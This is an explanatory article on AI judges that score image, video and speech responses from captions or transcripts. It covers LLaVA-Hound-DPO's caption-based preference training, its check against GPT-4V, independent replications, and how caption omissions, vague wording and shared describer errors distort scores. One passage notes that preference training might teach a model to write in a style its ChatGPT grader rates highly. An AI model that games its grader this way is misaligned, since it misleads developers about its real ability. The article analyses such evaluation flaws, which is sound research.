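# Reward models that judge responses from a description of the input

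## What does it mean to judge a response through a description of the input?

A reward model is a program that takes a request and a response and returns a number rating the response. Developers usually train one on human choices between pairs of responses, then use its ratings to compare or improve other AI systems. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the most common design, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, r. Training adjusts the model so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one a person would prefer. The predicted probability that response 1 beats response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

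An AI judge does similar work without special training. A developer gives a general language model grading instructions, the request and one or more responses, and the model returns a score or a verdict. Lambert notes that such judges tend to trail trained reward models on tests made for reward models, but they are easy to set up and many developers now use them to produce training data.

When a request is purely textual, the judge can read everything the response is about. An answer to a question about a video, photograph, phone call or long case file is harder to judge, because its correctness depends on material outside the conversation. The developer can give that material to a judge that accepts it, or have it written up as a caption, transcript or summary and give the judge only that text.

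### From raw input to score

In a ten-second video, a woman lifts a red cup from a shelf, fills it with tea and puts it on a table. The video is the raw input, x. A raw input can be any image, video, recording, document or screen record that a response is about. Someone asks a question, q: "What does the woman put on the table?"

A describer turns x into a text description, c. The describer may be a captioning model, a speech recogniser or a paid annotator. Here c is "A woman takes a cup from a shelf, pours tea into it and places it on a table." This description is accurate but omits the colour.

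Designers differ on whether the describer should know the question. In *VisIT-Bench*, Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had annotators write each image caption for a particular instruction, with exact colours where the instruction asked about colours. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) withheld the user's instruction from the model that described their screenshots, because seeing the instruction made the model more likely to report page elements that suited the task but were not on the screen.

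The model under test receives x and q, but normally not c, and produces a response, y. Suppose one model answers y₁, "a red cup of tea", and another y₂, "a blue cup of tea".

The description judge receives c, q and one of the responses, and returns the description score, S(c,q,y). The goal is to know the true score, R(x,q,y), which is the score the response deserves given the raw input. Researchers have to estimate R, by careful human judgement or by a verifiable check where the task allows one. A raw-input judge, which receives x itself, also only estimates R and can be wrong. The description score closely resembles a surrogate endpoint in medicine, a quick measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for an outcome such as survival.

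For the cup, R(x,q,y₁) is higher than R(x,q,y₂), but c gives the judge that produces S no reason to prefer red to blue. The judge may accept both answers or mark both down for an unsupported detail, and a tie is the better outcome. The worse outcome is a ranking reversal, in which S and R put two responses, or two models, in opposite order. This can happen because language models have biases left over from their training. If this judge favours blue cups, y₂ gets the higher description score.

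A description is sufficient if it contains everything in the raw input that bears on the comparison. Adding the word "red" would make this caption sufficient for comparing y₁ with y₂. Even without that word, the caption is sufficient for comparing "a cup of tea" with "a plate of biscuits", so sufficiency depends on the responses being compared as well as on the caption.

Many judges used in practice also receive a reference answer. *MMOU* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about web videos up to two hours long, uses GPT-5 to grade free-form answers. GPT-5 receives the question, a correct answer written by an annotator who watched the video, a detailed audio-visual caption and the response. It then gives marks from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, faithfulness and clarity. Correctness makes up half of the overall score, and the other criteria share the rest.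 The judge checks correctness mainly against the reference answer, but for faithfulness either the reference answer or the caption can support a claim. If the reference answer is "a red cup of tea", the judge can immediately mark down a response that says the cup is blue. The caption matters most for claims that the reference answer does not cover, such as a remark about the woman's jumper.

### How developers use the scores

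The simplest use of the scores is to compare models. Goel and colleagues rank eight models by their average score over many questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.90 and Qwen3-Omni-30B-Instruct next at 2.86. If questions like the one about the cup were common in such a test, and the judge had only captions, a model that recognises colours would score the same on those questions as a model that guesses them.

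A second use is picking the best of several responses. In best-of-n sampling, a model produces n responses to one request, the judge scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The model does not change. If the leading candidates differ only in the colour of the cup, the choice between them is arbitrary.

Scores can also supply training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same request, and it needs no separate reward model while the training runs. In the notation used here, the loss that Lambert derives for a single pair is

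−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x,q) / π₀(y⁺|x,q)] − β log [π(y⁻|x,q) / π₀(y⁻|x,q)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training, and β sets how closely the training holds the model to that copy. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The description c is not in the formula and affects training only through the choice of which response counts as y⁺. A tie over the cup would normally produce no pair, but a judge biased towards "blue" would produce one that trains the model to answer "blue" even though its own input contains the red cup.

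*SynPO* (2025) builds pairs of this kind for video captioning. A text model rates a caption of the whole video from 0 to 5 by comparing it with captions of the video's segments, mainly looking for conflicting entities or actions. The prompt includes a warning that the segment captions are not fully accurate and an instruction to tolerate minor deviations. This is sensible, but when the captions conflict, a judge given only text cannot tell which one is wrong.

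In reinforcement learning, the score is the training signal. The model generates responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes responses that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Equal scores for red and blue favor neither answer, but if the judge consistently scores one slightly higher, training makes that answer more likely each time the situation recurs, and a training run may contain thousands of batches.

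### Why judge from text at all

The practice began partly out of necessity. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the image assistant LLaVA, judged answers with a version of GPT-4 that could not process images. The judge received the question, a textual description of the image and two assistants' answers, and scored the answers from 1 to 10. Bitton and colleagues compared image assistants in much the same way, using captions written by their annotators.

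Models that accept images, audio and video have since made descriptions unnecessary, and cost is now one of the main reasons to use them. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) trained the video model LLaVA-Hound using a judge that read captions. They paid $1.50 per million tokens for text judging, compared with $30 for a judge that took in the frames. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.) Those prices are old, but part of the saving does not depend on them, because a describer processes a video once and the judge can reuse the caption for every response to every question about that video.

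Another reason to judge from a description is that the input may be too long for the judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested small, fast judging models on pairs of responses to long texts. Two of them, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, accept at most 32,000 tokens and could not process most of the longest items. Their accuracy was about 46% with those items counted as errors, and 73.8% and 70.4% on the items they answered. A summary would have fit within the limit, but summarizing is not the only remedy. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) grade model-written summaries of legal cases that often exceed 100,000 tokens. One of their methods compares each summary with a reference. The other uses an agent to look things up in the source documents, which is competitive with reading them in full and takes at least 36% fewer tokens.

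Judging from a description is not always faster than judging the raw input. To score spoken conversations, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, run a transcriber, separate classifiers for age, gender, emotion and sarcasm, and a model that describes tone of voice. A text model then uses the results to give a mark from 1 to 5. This process was too slow for reinforcement learning, so they trained a smaller reward model to reproduce its scores directly from the two recordings. The smaller model is a raw-input judge, but it learned what to reward from a description judge, including that judge's errors.

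Text models have also often been better graders than models that take in sound. Yang and colleagues found that audio models tended to infer a speaker's mood from the words rather than the voice. *Game-Time* (2025), which transcribes both sides of a spoken dialogue with timings, reports that an audio judge was workable but cost more and agreed less with people. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), judges working from raw audio barely matched the human ranking of models on tone and background sound, with rank correlations as low as 0.04 and 0.10 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Claude Sonnet 4, working from transcripts, reached 0.88 and 0.89. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage of transcripts, because the judges were different models and the transcripts already included notes on laughter and other sounds, which Claude therefore didn't have to detect.

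Finally, people can read a description, so when a verdict looks wrong, a developer can check whether the error began there. Pan and colleagues list this readability as a benefit of judging screenshots through text, along with the option of running the whole system on cheap local models.

### Adding a description, and describing the response

Some judges receive both a caption and the raw input. *VCap* (2026) trains captioning models with a judge that takes the image or video as ground truth and a reference caption as auxiliary context. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) includes a baseline of the same type. Its prompt warns that the reference caption may be incomplete or mistaken, and tells the judge not to penalise a correct detail just because the reference lacks it. A judge that has the image can follow this rule and correct for errors in the caption, because it can check the detail against the image.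 A judge that has only the description c cannot, because it has no way to tell whether a detail absent from c is invented or accurate.

A developer can also describe the response. Yang and colleagues describe both the user's turn and the reply in words, because the reply is speech and a text model cannot process it. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), the judge reads a summary of 80 or 120 tokens instead of the full document that a search system returned. For a large collection, this cuts the estimated cost from about $102 to $23 or $34. The judge loses information about the response y, so it may know exactly what the user wanted and still misjudge the document because the summary dropped the relevant paragraph.

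### Fixed inputs and produced records

The cup video is fixed before anyone answers a question about it, but when an agent operates a computer, its response changes the input. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) represents an agent's run as a sequence (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T, s_T₊₁), where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action, and defines the judge as a function from the instruction and the run to 0 or 1. The actions are the response, and every screenshot after the first depends on them, so the raw input is a function of the response, x(y).

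Suppose the instruction is to put a red cup in a shopping basket. One agent adds a red cup, another adds a blue one, and the describer writes "the basket contains one cup" for both. As in the video example, the description omits the detail the judge needs to tell the responses apart. Describing what each agent did also introduces a new problem. When the input is fixed, both responses are judged against the same description, including its mistakes. When each agent produces its own record, the describer may misread one agent's screen and not the other's, so the comparison partly measures the describer. Every attempt also needs its own description, whereas a fixed input needs only one. And because an agent's actions determine what appears on the screen, training can change the descriptions along with the behaviour.

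## How was a caption-based reward built and checked for video models?

LLaVA-Hound-DPO (Zhang et al., April 2024) is the clearest early case of a video model trained on scores based on video descriptions. Video models of the time often gave fluent answers that did not match the video, and human preference data to correct them was expensive. An earlier project had paid $3,000 for 10,000 human preferences. Instead of having people watch the videos and judge the answers, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT, used as a text-only model, judge them from a caption.

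### Building the preference pairs

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepted images but not video, to write one detailed caption for each of 900,000 videos. They gave it ten evenly spaced frames per video. Of these videos, 400,000 came from the WebVid collection, 450,000 from VIDAL and 50,000 from ActivityNet, which shows human activities. A caption is roughly 140 tokens long, while a video typically takes 2,048.

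ChatGPT then wrote three questions, with answers, for each caption in a large sample. It was instructed to avoid anything that the caption did not contain or imply. The answers later served as reference answers, so the judge's evidence was the same caption that the question and reference answer came from.

The model itself follows the design of Video-LLaVA, an existing video model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues first trained it to write captions and then fine-tuned it on 240,000 of the question-answer pairs, with image data mixed in at both stages. The result, LLaVA-Hound-SFT, is the starting point against which they measure the effect of the reward. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers.)

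To collect preferences, this model was given 20,000 questions and answered each one six times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. ChatGPT received the question, the reference answer, the caption and one response, then wrote a short explanation and gave a score from 1 to 5. In one example, the question is which symbol someone draws second on a sheet of paper. The caption mentions a yen sign, so a response that says "dollar sign" gets a 2.

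For each question, they randomly picked one response that scored 3 or more as the preferred response and one that scored below 3 as the rejected one. (A diagram in the paper instead pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest.) They dropped questions where all six responses met the threshold of 3 or all six fell below it. About 17,000 pairs remained, so the model had given both passing and failing answers to roughly 85% of the questions. Finally, they trained the model on those pairs with DPO.

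Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the scoring at under $20, which looks too low. At their price of $1.50 per million tokens, $20 buys about 13 million tokens, or 111 for each of the 120,000 responses, and the caption alone takes about 140. The figure also leaves out the cost of having GPT-4V write the captions. Even if the scoring cost several times $20, it would still have been far cheaper than collecting human preferences.

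### The check against GPT-4V

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge given captions agrees with one that sees the video by having GPT-4V score some of the same responses from video frames. They sampled 200 videos from each collection, with one question per video and two responses, one that ChatGPT had preferred and one that it had not. A content filter blocked some requests, leaving 490 videos with both responses scored.

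GPT-4V gave higher scores on average, 3.5 against ChatGPT's 2.9. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, which the paper calls moderate. About 75% of ChatGPT's scores were within 1.31 points of GPT-4V's. Because both judges gave whole-number scores on a five-point scale, those scores differed by at most one point, and the remaining quarter or so differed by two or more.

The most important figure for training is how often the two judges preferred the same response. Excluding ties, they did so on 71.2% of pairs from WebVid, 73.9% from VIDAL and 73.7% from ActivityNet. In the version of the paper that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4V agreed with ChatGPT's preference on 286 of the 490 pairs (58%) and preferred the other response on 107 (22%). It must therefore have given equal scores on the remaining 97 (20%). If the 17,000 training pairs were similar, GPT-4V would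 have reversed ChatGPT's preference on about 3,700 of them, though some of those reversals would be GPT-4V's own mistakes.

The test cannot isolate the effect of replacing frames with a caption, because ChatGPT also had a reference answer and GPT-4V did not. GPT-4V's instructions still told it to compare the response with one. A judge without a reference answer may well be more lenient, which could explain part of the gap in mean scores and some of the disagreement.

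A second flaw probably raised agreement. GPT-4V wrote the captions, so when it misread a video, its caption could pass the error to ChatGPT. In the 2025 version's human check of 75 captions, annotators found 21 errors in 14 captions and 12 omissions in 8. One caption puts "Johnny's BBQ" on a shirt that reads "Jimmy's BBQ". A question about that shirt would have had a wrong reference answer, and GPT-4V, scoring from the frames, might have misread the shirt again and agreed with ChatGPT. Nobody knows whether this effect was larger than that of the missing answer key.

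The annotators may also have missed some errors. Another caption describes a truck approaching with its engine growing louder. They noted that the truck was driving away but did not list the engine sound as an error, though GPT-4V must have invented it because it received only frames without audio.

That human check covered only the captions. No person scored the responses, so the study has no direct estimate of the true score. The "above 70%" figure measures agreement between two models.

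The choice of questions also made the test easier. ChatGPT wrote each question from a caption, so the caption very likely contained the answer. People who watch a video also ask about things the caption left out, and the test did not measure how the judge handles those questions. This matters less for the training run, because its 20,000 questions came from captions in the same way.

ChatGPT had already rated one response above the other in every pair used in the check, and pairs with a clear gap are easier to agree on than close ones. Picking one better and one worse response per question also tends to raise a correlation. The sample was reasonable for DPO, which needs only pairs like these. Finding the best of six good responses, or supplying rewards for reinforcement learning, would require the same judge to order close responses as well, and agreement would probably be lower.

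Zhang and colleagues write in the body of the paper that the findings "cautiously support" their evaluation method. They use stronger language in the abstract, where they refer to "robust alignment" with GPT-4V.

### What the training achieved

The first test used three existing sets of questions about short videos, MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA. Each question has a one-word reference answer, and ChatGPT decides whether the model's response matches it. Average accuracy rose from 62.65% for LLaVA-Hound-SFT to 70.75% for LLaVA-Hound-DPO. Of the three sets, MSRVTT-QA had the largest gain, from 58.7% to 70.2%. The 2025 version adds NExT-QA, where accuracy rose from 60.60% to 74.27%.

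Most of the objections to the check do not apply to these results. The questions and answers did not come from GPT-4V's captions, and the grader's input included no caption, so errors and omissions in those captions cannot have inflated the gain. But the grader was still a version of ChatGPT, and preference training could have taught the model to write in a way that ChatGPT rates highly. Absolute scores also varied widely with the version used. LLaVA-Hound-DPO averaged between 70.75% and 82.03% across three versions, although the gain from DPO stayed between 7 and 10 points and the ranking of the seven models did not change.

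There is also some evidence that the scores themselves were useful. When Zhang and colleagues ran DPO with the reference answer as preferred and the model's answer as rejected, accuracy on their benchmark fell by about 3 points.

That benchmark consists of new questions that ChatGPT wrote from GPT-4V captions. ChatGPT grades the responses using the caption, and a score of 3 or more counts as correct. DPO raised average accuracy from 66.06% to 75.50% on videos from the three collections used in training, and from 56.50% to 66.21% on four other collections.

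This benchmark uses the same describer, style of question and judge as the training data, and this overlap visibly affects the results. Three of the video collections also appear in the existing tests, so the two kinds of question can be compared. The averages below all use the same version of ChatGPT as grader.

| Questions about MSVD, MSRVTT and TGIF videos | Video-LLaVA | LLaVA-Hound-SFT | LLaVA-Hound-DPO |
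|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, one-word answers | 71.02% | 74.83% | 82.03% |
| Questions written from GPT-4V captions | 34.40% | 63.65% | 71.98% |

LLaVA-Hound-SFT, trained on GPT-4V captions and questions based on them, leads Video-LLaVA by 4 points on the existing questions and by 29 on the caption-based ones. The new benchmark therefore greatly favours models trained on similar data. But preference training with DPO adds 7.2 points on the existing questions and 8.3 on the caption-based ones, so the benchmark doesn't seem to inflate that gain by much.

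The average scores improved less than the pass rates. On the new MSVD questions, the pass rate rose by 6.65 percentage points, but the mean score only rose from 3.09 to 3.12. A response that moves from failing to passing gains at least one point, so the higher pass rate alone would have raised the mean by about 0.07, and some other responses must have lost marks. Zhang and colleagues had split their training pairs at a score of 3, which is also the pass mark, so it is not surprising that the pass rate improved most.

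In 2025 they advised using the benchmark only for developing models and treating its numbers as "indicative rather than definitive", because the captions contain uncorrected errors. They had used it to select their best model before running the public tests. This kept them from tuning on the public test data, but it meant that a description judge picked the model.

### Independent tests

Several groups have since tested the recipe as a baseline for their own methods, usually calling it Hound-DPO. They had little reason to tune it carefully, so their results may understate how well it works.

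Two other papers also report gains from Hound-DPO on short open-ended questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VistaDPO*, applied it to a different model, PLLaVA. Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.3% on MSVD-QA, from 62.0% to 73.1% on MSRVTT-QA and from 77.5% to 79.9% on TGIF-QA, but fell from 56.3% to 54.7% on a fourth set, ActivityNet-QA. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, found gains of 3 to 4 points on the first three sets with a stronger model, LLaVA-Video.

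Multiple-choice tests don't need an AI grader, because a program can check which option the model picked. Zhang and colleagues had left them out, saying they were interested in open-ended answers. Three later papers report results on the same three multiple-choice benchmarks: the paper by Wang and colleagues, *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and *VideoPASTA* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2025). The table gives the change in percentage points after Hound-DPO.

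| Model | Tested by | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | Wang and colleagues | −0.1 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| LongVA | Li and colleagues | +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | Kulkarni and Fazli | −2.3 | −2.3 | −1.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Kulkarni and Fazli | −1.5 | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | Kulkarni and Fazli | +1.4 | +0.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Kulkarni and Fazli | −4.4 | −2.3 | +1.0 |

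Across the seven benchmarks that Kulkarni and Fazli used, 23 of 28 results got worse. The gains for LongVA are real but small, and Li and colleagues got slightly larger gains on all three benchmarks just by fine-tuning LongVA on answers that a text model had written from captions.

The captions may not be the cause, because Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they also trained LLaVA-Video on preferences from a judge that sees the video. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on MSRVTT-QA but only 0.2 on Video-MME. Preference training on open-ended answers may do little for multiple-choice questions, whichever judge supplies the preferences. The age of the data may also contribute. The responses in the original 17,000 pairs came from LLaVA-Hound-SFT, so a newer model that trains on them is learning from mistakes it may no longer make.

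Kulkarni and Fazli also tested the released LLaVA-Hound-DPO model directly. It scored 36.7% on LongVideoBench, 41.1% on MLVU and 34.2% on Video-MME. Li and colleagues list higher scores of 39.1%, 47.3% and 39.9% for Video-LLaVA, whose design LLaVA-Hound-DPO follows. The gap can't be attributed to the reward, because the two papers may have used different settings and the released model had also been through caption training and fine-tuning. Still, the original paper suggested that LLaVA-Hound-DPO would be well ahead.

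Another aim of the original paper was to reduce hallucination, meaning claims about things that are not in the video. Huang and colleagues found mixed results. On the VideoHallucer benchmark, Hound-DPO raised PLLaVA's accuracy on questions about invented content from 55.5% to 58.1%, but lowered its accuracy on basic questions from 75.1% to 69.3% and its overall score from 38.1% to 36.2%. On the EventHallusion benchmark, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 60.6% to 45.7%. The score for open descriptions rose from 6.1% to 9.8%, although the text of their paper reports a decline.

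### How later work changed the recipe

Some researchers gave the judge both the video and a description of it. *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2024), which appeared shortly before LLaVA-Hound, gives a video model detailed descriptions as extra context when it chooses between responses. Its model scored 76.4% on MSVD-QA and 63.0% on MSRVTT-QA, below LLaVA-Hound-DPO's 80.7% and 70.2%, but the two models had different training data, so the scores don't show which judge is better. In *ISR-DPO* (2024), the video model judges its own responses using the video and a description that it rewrites in each round. The rewriting is meant to counter the tendency of such judges to rely on prior knowledge from language and neglect the video.

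Other researchers made preference pairs without asking a judge to rank responses. Li and colleagues have the model answer once from the relevant frames and once from irrelevant or missing ones, and treat the first answer as better. It isn't always better, so GPT-4o-mini reads captions of the frames and removes pairs that look wrong. Because this filter still relies on descriptions, it has much the same blind spots as a description-based judge. Kulkarni and Fazli prompt the model to make specific mistakes about space, time or continuity, and use a text model only to check that the good and bad answers really differ. Huang and colleagues had people annotate 3,878 videos to produce 7,200 question-answer pairs. Video-LLaVA trained on this data with ordinary DPO scored 38.1% on VideoHallucer, compared with 29.5% for Hound-DPO. The human data was written to target hallucination, which probably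 accounts for part of that lead.

Judging from descriptions has also become a standard baseline. *VideoJudge* (2025) compares judges that process the video frames with text models that read descriptions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

The original 17,000 Hound pairs are also still in use, partly because there are few alternatives. In May 2026, *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* still described large, high-quality preference data for video understanding as scarce, and offered 35,000 new examples from a fully automated process. Wang and colleagues used the Hound pairs, along with 34,000 of ChatGPT's individual scores, to train a reward model that sees the video. They describe their combined training set as human preference data, but the preferences in this part are ChatGPT's. Their reward model reached 84.0% accuracy on 1,000 test examples from the same source. Since the correct answers in that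 test are also ChatGPT's preferences, the figure measures how well a model that sees the video has learned to imitate one that judges from a description.

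## What does a description leave out or get wrong?

Checkers of the LLaVA-Hound captions found both errors and omissions, and the two affect a judge differently. *Read Before You Use* (Kim, Min and Jung, 2026) gives real examples of both, from a study of AI agents that save images from earlier work and answer questions about them later. One image shows a Windows desktop with a small loading spinner beside the mouse cursor. Two models each described it in a short paragraph, without knowing what anyone would ask. GPT-4o-mini's caption mentions the icons, the time and the date but not the spinner. Qwen3-VL-4B's caption places the cursor over "a small gear icon".

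### Missing and invented details

Suppose someone asks what is next to the cursor in an image, and two models answer "a loading spinner" and "a warning triangle". GPT-4o-mini's caption supports neither answer. The judge may still choose correctly by guessing the spinner, because spinners often appear beside cursors, but the same guess would be wrong if the image showed a warning triangle.

Omissions also distort comparisons between a brief response and a detailed one. If one response lists the desktop icons and the other also mentions the spinner, a judge that penalises unsupported details will prefer the first, although the second is just as accurate and more informative. A judge that accepts unsupported details avoids this mistake, but it will also accept an invented warning triangle. No rule for unsupported details can avoid both errors, because the caption mentions neither the spinner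 nor the triangle.

Qwen3-VL-4B's caption matches the answer "a gear icon" and conflicts with "a loading spinner", so a careful judge will prefer the gear icon, reversing the correct ranking. This is worse than an omission because nothing in the text gives the judge a reason to doubt the caption.

The table shows the likely verdict on a single claim in a response.

| | Claim is in the description | Claim is not in the description |
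|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | The judge accepts it, correctly | The judge marks it down as invented or lets it pass; if the description contradicts it, the judge wrongly rejects it |
| Claim is false | The judge accepts it, wrongly | The judge marks it down or lets it pass, as it would a true claim; if the description contradicts it, the judge correctly rejects it |

When the description omits relevant information, the verdict depends on how the judge treats missing evidence. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions about images. Given no caption, the text model Qwen2.5-72B chose "cannot answer" about 93% of the time. That is encouraging, but a judge that must give a mark from 1 to 5 has no "cannot answer" option.

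### Wording that is too coarse

A description can mention the relevant detail but be too vague to show which of two responses is correct. "Several people are boarding a bus" fits both "three people" and "five people". "A man is standing beside a horse" doesn't specify which side he is on, and "a woman pours tea and moves a cup" doesn't make clear which she does first. Both responses then have partial support, so the false one looks less suspicious than it would if the description omitted the detail entirely.

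Another image from Kim and colleagues shows a whiteboard with crossed-out resignation dates in a corner, a sign that the plan on the board was still changing. Qwen3-VL-4B's caption mentions "scribbled dates" and, separately, some underlined text. If one response describes the dates as crossed out and another describes them as underlined, the caption fits the second slightly better.

Speech transcripts lose even more. In one test from *ParaS2S*, the speech project introduced earlier, a user says, "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house," happily in one recording and angrily in the other. The two transcripts are identical, but "That's wonderful!" is a good reply to the happy recording and a bad reply to the angry one.

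A transcript leaves out the speaker's voice and tone, so the ParaS2S judge of Yang and colleagues reads transcripts together with labels for the user's voice and a few words on the tone of the reply. To test the judge, they collected replies to 200 prompts in each of four categories (age, gender, emotion and sarcasm) and had three experts score every reply. An audio model that judged the recordings directly reached a correlation of 0.618 with the experts. The text judge reached 0.776 when it received the correct labels for the user's speech, and 0.723 when models predicted them. Some of the replies were deliberately unsuitable and therefore easy to mark down, which probably raised all three correlations.

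More labels did not always help. With correct labels for the user and no information about how the reply sounded, the correlation was 0.757. Adding a description of the reply's tone raised it to 0.776, but adding an emotion label instead lowered it to 0.731. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because tones such as "reassuring" or "apologetic" don't fit into a short list of emotions. The coarse label was worse than none, presumably because the judge treated it as evidence.

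Even the best version of the judge scored too high on some kinds of prompt and too low on others. On the emotion prompts, the judge gave three speech models average scores of 3.5 to 3.7, while the experts gave them 2.4 to 2.7. On the gender prompts, its averages were too low, at 2.8 to 3.1 compared with the experts' 3.5 to 3.7. Across all categories, though, it ranked eight speech systems in the same order as the experts, except for one neighbouring pair that it swapped.

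The scores were also useful for training. Reinforcement learning with the smaller reward model, which learned from the predicted-label version, raised the speech model Kimi-Audio from 3.96 to 4.38 on the benchmark. This gain is weak evidence by itself because the benchmark uses nearly the same judge, but a human evaluation also found an improvement.

### Mistakes that the describer and the model share

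A describer and the model under test can misread an input in the same way. Another ParaS2S prompt is "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!", spoken sarcastically. A speech model that ignores tone replies with thanks. If the describer also ignores tone, it labels the remark sincere. The judge then sees a compliment followed by a gracious reply and gives a high score, while a better model that detects the sarcasm and apologises gets a lower one.

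This combination is realistic, because Yang and colleagues found that most speech models, like the audio judges, infer the speaker's mood from the words. To prevent this, they trained their labelling models on recordings of the same sentence spoken in different styles, so that the models could not infer the label from the words. Compared with training on sentences that each appeared only once, this raised the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.645 to 0.684 on emotion and from 0.669 to 0.703 on sarcasm, but made almost no difference for age.

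Mistakes that the describer shares with a model being judged are more harmful than random ones. Random errors sometimes hurt one model and sometimes another, so much of their effect cancels out over many questions, but shared errors consistently favour the models that most resemble the describer. If Qwen3-VL-4B had to say what is beside the cursor in the desktop image, it might well wrongly answer "a gear icon" and get full marks. Choosing a describer from another developer should reduce the problem, but models trained on similar data can still misread the same images. There are few direct measurements of how often this happens.

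### How often is a description enough?

For the VisIT-Bench captions mentioned earlier, Bitton and colleagues asked annotators to include enough detail for someone who could not see the image to follow the instruction. In a test on 150 images, GPT-4 answered correctly in 91% of cases from these captions, but in only 31% from captions by BLIP-2, a general captioning model. The annotators knew the instruction and were people rather than a 2023 captioning model, and the test cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Their captions rarely left out what mattered. In checks across the benchmark, reviewers blamed the caption for a failure in only 3.6% of single-image cases and 6.0% of cases with several images.

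Newer models write much better captions, even when they haven't seen the question. *CaptionQA* contains 33,027 questions about 657 images, after a filter removed questions that a text model could often guess. GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly from the images, and Qwen2.5-72B scored about 9 points lower using GPT-5's captions. The gap was 16 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32 for the small open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

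Only part of this gap comes from the captions. Qwen2.5-72B may misread a caption that contains the answer, and GPT-5 helped to write and screen the questions, which probably raises its score from the images. The gap also varies with the type of image. With GPT-5's captions, it was about 5 points on shopping pages, where most of the useful information is already text, and 14 on scenes from robotics and first-person video.

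Longer captions help only up to a point. Average scores rose by 34 points when captions grew from about 20 words to more than 300, but making the longer captions about 50% longer added less than half a point.

Kim and colleagues tested captions on questions that arise after an agent has finished its work. They began with 245 saved memories that an AI model judged to contain enough information to answer a question when reference captions replaced the images. The model then judged the memories again with new captions, written without seeing the question. 60.8% of the memories still contained everything needed with GPT-4o-mini's captions, and 67.3% did with Qwen3-VL-4B's. Most of the others had lost only some of the necessary facts. Both captioners are fairly weak by current standards, so a stronger one would probably lose less.

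They also had Qwen3-VL-4B answer the questions. It was right 53.9% of the time from the images, 48.6% from its own captions and 75.6% from the reference captions. The last figure is helped by the choice of memories, since the reference captions were known to cover all of them. Still, it shows that a model can do better with a complete description than with the image. Ordinary captions lost that advantage because they left things out.

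Scientific figures are a harder test because their captions are written for readers who can see the figure. *Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 235 questions about research papers, each involving nine figure panels on average. Mean accuracy was 46.1% with the figures and 38.7% with only the papers' own captions. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 fell from 67.7% to 49.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 50.2% to 25.1%, dropping from fourth place to joint last. Intern-S2, the weakest model with the figures, improved from 26.8% to 36.6% without them.

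The captions were much less useful for checking how a model reached its conclusion. The models' answers stated 51.1% of the observations that experts considered necessary when the models had the figures, and 26.5% when they had only the captions. A judge limited to those captions might recognise a correct conclusion but be unable to check the evidence given for it. Accuracy rose to 73.5% when Li and colleagues gave the models expert-written statements of the relevant evidence along with the figures.

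Captions can also be enough for many reasoning problems. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model working from captions correctly answered over 75% of a set of visual reasoning questions. The captions came from the two larger of four Qwen2.5-VL models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Some of the questions may have been solvable without a caption, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the captions' contribution.

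All of these studies measure whether a model can answer a question from text, which is different from judging responses. A judge can sometimes compare responses without knowing the answer. For example, even though the caption "There is a green bus" doesn't reveal where the bus is going, a judge can use it to prefer "The bus is going to Bembridge" to "The red tram is going to the harbour." But a long response makes many claims besides the direct answer, and a caption that answers the question may not cover them. The 60.8% and 67.3% are therefore not estimates of how often a judge would order two responses correctly, which could be higher or lower.

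VisIT-Bench tests judgement more directly. Bitton and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of responses using the annotators' captions. When all five human raters preferred the same response, GPT-4 agreed with them 94% of the time. This is a good result, but the conditions were favourable because annotators wrote the captions for the instruction and the figure covers only pairs on which the raters were unanimous.

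### Descriptions written for the question

The simplest remedy for omissions is to show the describer the question. Human annotators handled this well in VisIT-Bench, but a model may invent details that the question suggests. Pan and colleagues withheld the instruction because of this risk. Showing the describer the candidate responses would be even riskier, because a model that has just read about a gear icon may be more likely to report one that isn't there.

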